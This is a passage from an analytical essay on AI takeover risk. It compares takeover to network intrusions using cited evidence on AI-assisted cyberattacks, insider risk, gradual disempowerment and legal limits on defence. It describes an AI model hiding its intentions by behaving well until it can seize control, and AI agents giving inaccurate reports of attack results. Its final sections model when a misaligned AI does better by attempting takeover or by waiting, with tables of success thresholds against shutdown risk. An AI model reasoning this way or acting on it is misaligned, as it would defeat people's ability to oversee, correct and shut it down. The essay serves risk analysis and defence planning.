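Claude also slowed the attackers down by sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. At the time, Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The Zero Energy results suggest that the obstacle is now much smaller, at least where the model can check whether an attack has worked.

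Most of the thirty targets apparently kept the attackers out, but this protected only those targets. The campaign still achieved something, because spies who attack thirty organisations don't need to get into all of them.

Anthropic ended the campaign by monitoring its own service. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over about ten days it investigated, banned the accounts, and warned the affected organisations. Access to Claude was a stage shared by all the intrusions, so a single detection there could interrupt attacks on organisations that had noticed nothing. However, the detection came after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

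Attackers can avoid that stage by running a model on their own computers, where the company that made it can't see how they use it or ban them. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performs about as well on its shorter hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and another leading model that had come out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 may not match Opus 4.6 on long attacks, but Opus 4.6 completed half of The Last Ones on average.

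### What the NCSC saw in autumn 2026

The NCSC's statements in autumn 2026 show how quickly the situation outside the laboratory changed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne did not expect AI to invent new kinds of attack.

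Three weeks later the rise had begun, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), which describes an NCSC post on attacks since September by people using AI agents. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined freely available hacking software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

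These findings partly support both views. Known defences still stop the attacks, so an organisation with those defences can break the chain, much as the kill-chain view predicts. But cheap agents make it more likely that someone will look for the gaps an organisation has missed. More attempts also make a break-in more likely, even if the defences are as good as before.

The attacks also probably fall short of what the best models can do. Zero Energy had strong defences and was still compromised, while the attackers that the NCSC describes mostly exploited lapses in basic security, probably partly because they were using weaker models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If downloadable models stayed four months behind, anyone could have a comparable model by about March 2027. The delay may be longer for attacks that require many steps.

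Defenders can use agents too, but not as freely. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains this with researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker has to work out whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection, and an agent can help with both. A defender who already knows how to fix a system may still need permission from the people who depend on it, and money or staff from people with other priorities.

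An agent's mistakes also usually do more harm to a defender than to an attacker. If an attacker's agent crashes a target machine, the attacker can usually move on to another, but if a defender's agent disconnects the wrong machine, a hospital may lose its patient records for the afternoon. A defender's agent that responds to a thousand alerts a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes ten mistakes a day in the company's own systems. Many managers would not accept that, whereas an attacker could make good use of an agent that succeeded only 30% of the time.

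Chismon nonetheless thought that defenders could do a lot to make agents usable. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a summary of joint work with the NCSC, mentions strengthening systems in advance and improving threat detection. Agents can do much of this without acting alone on a live system, for instance by looking for flaws in a copy of the software or sorting alerts for a person to handle. That avoids the worst mistakes, but the defence still depends on a person, who may be slower than the attack. Project Glasswing had the same problem when volunteers couldn't fix flaws as fast as AI found them.

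### Stages that no cyber range covers

All of these measurements are limited to computer networks. Cooling Tower comes closest to the physical world, but its industrial equipment is simulated. No cyber range tests whether a model can persuade officials to give it authority, keep people working for it, or stop them from taking back control. In AISI's tests, moreover, people told the models to attack. OpenAI's and AISI's incidents in July are better evidence than any score of whether a model would choose to attack by itself.

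It would also be a mistake to assume 98% or 99% reliability at other kinds of stages, because hacking suits AI systems unusually well. A model gets feedback on a command within seconds, and on a range it can retry thousands of times. An AI trying to persuade a government minister might wait weeks for the result, and a clumsy first try could make the second much harder. The model in the earlier example, which succeeded on half of its tries, could pass 97% of the steps on a range with five tries at each, but it would have only a 50% chance at a stage that allowed one try.

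## How an AI takeover would differ from a network break-in

In a typical network break-in, an outsider gets in and steals or damages something, and the victim can recover. An AI takeover might start inside the organisations it threatens, or happen without an attack, and people could not undo it. It would also be a far bigger task than any break-in. Some of these differences help the attacker and others help the defender, so evidence from computer security applies only partly to AI takeover.

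### An attacker who already has access

Organisations give AI systems access to their networks, data and staff because this makes the systems more useful. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that by June the US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had over 1.3 million users, and other AI models were running on classified networks. They argue that the government should treat such models like employees with security clearances, who could also misuse authorised access.

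An insider can skip much of the kill chain. In the example with seven stages and a 70% chance of success at each, an outsider succeeds about 8% of the time. An insider who skips the first five stages succeeds 49% of the time.

Known spies give some idea of how long a human insider can last. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences.

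| How long they passed information | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because authorities intercepted them first | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| One to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

About half of the most recent group of spies in the study spied for at least a year, whereas Mandiant's median for espionage by network intruders was 122 days. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for 20 years. The decline in long careers may show that counterespionage has improved, but some of it may be an illusion, because spies who began in 2005 and were still unsuspected in 2015 could not appear in the study.

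Companies are also slow to deal with insiders. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) reports that the organisations surveyed took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, and contained only 13% within 30 days. Only about a quarter of the incidents involved malicious insiders, who are harder to detect than outside attackers. Most of the rest were employees' mistakes.

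These comparisons favour the attacker, but they probably overstate how long an AI could hide a takeover attempt. A spy can succeed just by copying documents, whereas an AI would at some point have to change who is in control. An employer can also examine an AI more closely than it can a person, by putting the same model through thousands of invented situations, recording everything the model does and reading its reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still hold if a model gets past both. Most US insider programmes don't yet do this for AI, because their rules define an insider as a person.

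An AI insider might also have human help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the safety argument for an AI system at a company called RobotCorp with official British guidance on human insiders. The argument left out the possibility that the AI would manipulate employees, make a disloyal employee more capable, or let an outsider in.

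### When there is no attack to detect

An AI that starts inside the network still has to do something its owners would forbid. In other takeover scenarios, such as the gradual shift that Sotala described, people willingly hand over control. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two such scenarios.

In the first scenario, AI systems become very good at whatever people can measure. A police system learns to reduce reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime, and AI investment advisers learn to make their clients feel rich and influential. People fix the worst problems for a while, but the fixes become too complicated to devise without more AI. Human intentions gradually have less effect on what happens, though no AI planned that.

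The second story does have an attacker. Training produces some systems that seek influence, and they behave well because that is the best way to get it. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then no longer have a reason to cooperate, and a war or natural disaster may set off a collapse. It could also happen quietly, and generals might discover that the armed forces no longer follow their orders. These systems would pass most of the stages by doing their jobs well.

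In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why people might lose control even without influence-seeking AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Making every AI do what its designers intend would not prevent this loss of control, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

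A gradual catastrophe isn't always a takeover, because a collapse of civilisation could leave nobody in control, including AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks on household devices and the loss of nearly 40% of jobs. These harms make one another worse. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance.

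A gradual loss of control has stages in the sense that each step has to happen before the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a sequence in which AI becomes capable, organisations adopt it widely, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need. Preventing any one of these steps would therefore be enough to stop the sequence, as on any other route.

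In a gradual handover to AI, everyone may see each step, and each step may be legal and profitable. There is no hidden intruder for defenders to discover, and on the kill-chain view that discovery starts the response. Christiano doubts that there would be any moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, and he expects countries that slowed down to fall behind.

The difficulty is getting enough people to refuse to hand control to AI. If twenty competing companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping people in charge of their main decisions, there is only a 12% chance that all twenty will. One company giving in doesn't give AI control of society, but if that company becomes much more profitable, the others may have to copy it. A law that applied to all twenty would replace their separate decisions with a single one.

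In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out opposition. Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that would slow it. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and perhaps come into serious conflict over it, even before the most powerful systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of control would proceed smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, however, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people might use to resist.

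Both could be right at different times. People can strike, boycott and vote effectively while the economy and the state still need them. But once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), that system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The early stages of a gradual handover are therefore the most important to guard.

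### When the defender can't recover

The average data breach costs a company 4.99 million dollars, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). Companies take 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach, as ASIS's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports from the same research. Most companies can repair their systems, pay the costs and carry on, so it makes sense for them to judge their defences by their average results.

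A completed AI takeover differs from a network break-in because, by definition, people can't reverse it. A company that stops 95 out of 100 serious intrusions loses about 25 million dollars if each of the other five costs the average amount. If humanity stopped each takeover attempt with the same 95% reliability, it would have only a 0.6% chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts. To have a 90% chance, it would need to stop each one about 99.9% of the time. Security measures that are excellent by commercial standards could therefore be inadequate against takeover.

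There might be far fewer than a hundred takeover attempts. If there were three, a defence that stops 95% of attempts would have an 86% chance of stopping them all. The remaining one-in-seven risk is still very high for something permanent, and a defence that works well on average may fail against the most capable attacker. The permanence of a takeover supports the view that one unguarded route is enough.

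But the same definition makes the attacker's task harder. An AI that seized control of a country's power grid and lost it a week later would not have taken over. It has to keep control permanently, against people who want it back. The IRA's threat then applies in reverse, since people have to be lucky only once to regain control. If they had an independent 5% chance of doing so each year, the AI would have only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years.

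That chance would probably fall over time, because an AI in power could disarm its opponents and replace the workers it depended on. If the chance were 5% in the first year and halved every year after that, people would have only about a 10% chance of ever regaining control. The first months or years after a seizure of power therefore matter most, and defenders would benefit from preparing for them, for instance by keeping communications and weapons that no AI can reach.

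It may also be hard to tell when recovery has become impossible. In Christiano's second story, society passes that point while the automated systems are still working normally. A defender who planned to respond only to an open seizure of power would be too late.

### Many defenders, who have to obey the law

When a company discovers an intruder, its managers can order staff to disconnect the affected machines. Nobody has that authority over all the world's computers, which belong to many companies and governments, some of them rivals.

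The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that well-behaved AI systems might fail to protect the world from an out-of-control one, even if they had more resources. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An effective defence might also require drastic, illegal or widely unpopular actions, such as shutting down other people's computers before an attack, and the people in charge of the well-behaved systems would be reluctant to allow that.

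Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a related argument. Even if developers learn to make AI obey its owner, many people may end up owning systems that can improve themselves. Sooner or later an owner might tell one to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and develop weapons until it could win. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of giving such an order or losing control of their system, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. If the owner stayed in charge, the result would be a human dictatorship rather than an AI takeover. But an AI that spent years redesigning itself in secret might not stay under its owner's control.

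The proponents of the single domain theorem argue that a company running a defensive AI is liable for what the AI does, so the AI can't normally enter another owner's computers without permission. A police force might have the power to do so, but only within its jurisdiction and probably only after the hostile AI has broken a law. Meanwhile the hostile AI could steal money, pay people to help it and copy itself onto any server it could break into. If it gained power without breaking any law, defenders would have no legal grounds to stop it.

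The proponents acknowledge that obeying the law also has advantages. Defenders can openly use money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, while an AI in hiding has to disguise where its money comes from and who it works for. Governments could also give defensive AI wider powers, but an AI with enough authority to shut down any other system would itself be in a good position to take over.

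Dividing control of AI among many owners and countries makes it easier for a dangerous AI to get started, because it needs only one careless owner or one country with weak rules. But division may also make a takeover harder to complete. An intruder who wants data can ignore most of the world's networks, whereas to gain lasting control, an AI has to defeat, persuade or outlast every power that could stop it. If it had an 80% chance of overcoming each of ten powers, and those chances were independent, it would overcome all ten only 11% of the time. The powers' defences would be much less independent if they all relied on the same few AI models, so countries gain some protection by using different ones.

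### The size of the task

The number of opponents an AI would face is one reason to think intelligence alone would not be enough for a takeover. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore probably not outdo a whole society.

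Grace adds that an AI would normally gain power by taking part in the economy, but its owners would keep the proceeds. It would also lack legal rights and people's trust. These obstacles support the kill-chain view, because an AI that needs money, allies and permission must get through many more stages than one that needs only a clever plan.

*AI could defeat all of us combined* replies that AI systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people. With roughly human abilities, they could still come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together. Grace accepts that a large group of AI systems could achieve much more than one, and guesses that they would coordinate better than people do. So Grace's argument is strong when applied to a single, slightly superhuman AI, but weaker when applied to millions of copies. The copies would still have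 to coordinate against humanity without anyone noticing, and at least at first, each would need computing power that somebody else owns.

An AI also can't practise a takeover from beginning to end. It can practise hacking on test networks, and it may get a lot of experience of persuading individuals, but it has no safe way to find out how armies, governments and billions of people would respond to an attempt to rule them. Suppose a plan needs ten stages to succeed, and the AI has a 98% chance at each of the six it can practise and a 60% chance at each of the four it can't. The plan would succeed about 11% of the time, compared with 82% if the AI could practise all ten stages and had a 98% chance at each.

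An AI can't fully rehearse a takeover, but defenders can't fully rehearse their response either, and they may be as surprised as the AI. An AI that gains power gradually can also learn as it goes, by trying something small, seeing how people react and adjusting. The lack of rehearsal is therefore a much greater obstacle to a sudden seizure of power than to a slow one.

Finally, the defenders would have AI too. Grace points out that "humans" become more capable as their tools improve. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using AI tools in 2022. Some developers rely on a version of this argument. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, though Pachocki also warned against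 using this reason to excuse recklessness.

How much defensive AI helps depends on how fast events move and how far people can trust it. Grace thinks people with tools could match independent AI agents on large projects such as scientific research, but that the agents would have a substantial advantage when a situation was changing fast, as it probably would be in an open struggle for control. If people gave their own agents more independence to keep up, they would have to trust them more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI that starts out doing what its designers want may not continue to, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that don't, and that early success could make people complacent. Defensive AI would also need extensive access to the systems it protected, so it would already have that access if it turned against its users.

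### Whether an AI would wait

Most of these obstacles would shrink as an AI became more capable and people relied on it more, so it would have a reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants to tamper with the process that rewards it. People might shut it down if they found out, so it would have to behave well until it had a workable plan for taking over.

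The opposite argument is that an AI which waits may not survive long enough to act. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts this into a simple model. An AI receives a reward r in every period that it keeps running. It values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the previous period's, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares a lot about the future. People have a chance p of shutting it down in each period. If it never tries to take over, its expected total reward is

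V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over at once, it pays a one-time cost C but never has to fear being shut down:

V(take over) = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, where C is what the AI gives up to take over. The AI does better by taking over unless C is more than about 49r.

Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which leaves out the main reason to wait. If an attempt instead succeeds with probability q, and people permanently shut the AI down when it fails, then the attempt is worth 99qr, ignoring the cost. It is worthwhile only if q is above some minimum.

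| Chance of shutdown in each period | Chance of success at which an attempt becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI that feels secure should act only when almost certain to win, while one that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose by trying at worse odds. Developers often replace their models, so the bottom rows may be more realistic than they look.

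The table compares acting now with never acting. Saklakov argues that an AI in the model gains nothing by acting later, because its situation never changes. In reality, its chance of success might be rising. Suppose it would have a 20% chance of success now and a 40% chance in a year, and cares only about whether it eventually takes over. If it has a 30% chance of being shut down during the year, waiting gives it a 28% chance overall, so it should wait. If the chance of shutdown is 60%, waiting gives it only a 16% chance, so it should act now.

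Fear of each other could also make humans and a misaligned AI act early. A commentary from LawAI, which studies how law applies to AI, describes the two as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. People have reason to turn the AI off before it can resist, and the AI has reason to disable them first, although both would be better off without a fight. The commentary considers whether laws that applied directly to AI systems could change those incentives.

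An early attempt is usually better for defenders than a late one, because it comes from a weaker AI with more stages left to pass and may expose a problem that other systems share. Replacing models often might therefore help by forcing hostile ones to act before they are ready. But it would also lead to more attempts, so it helps only if defenders can stop nearly all of them and then fix what caused them.
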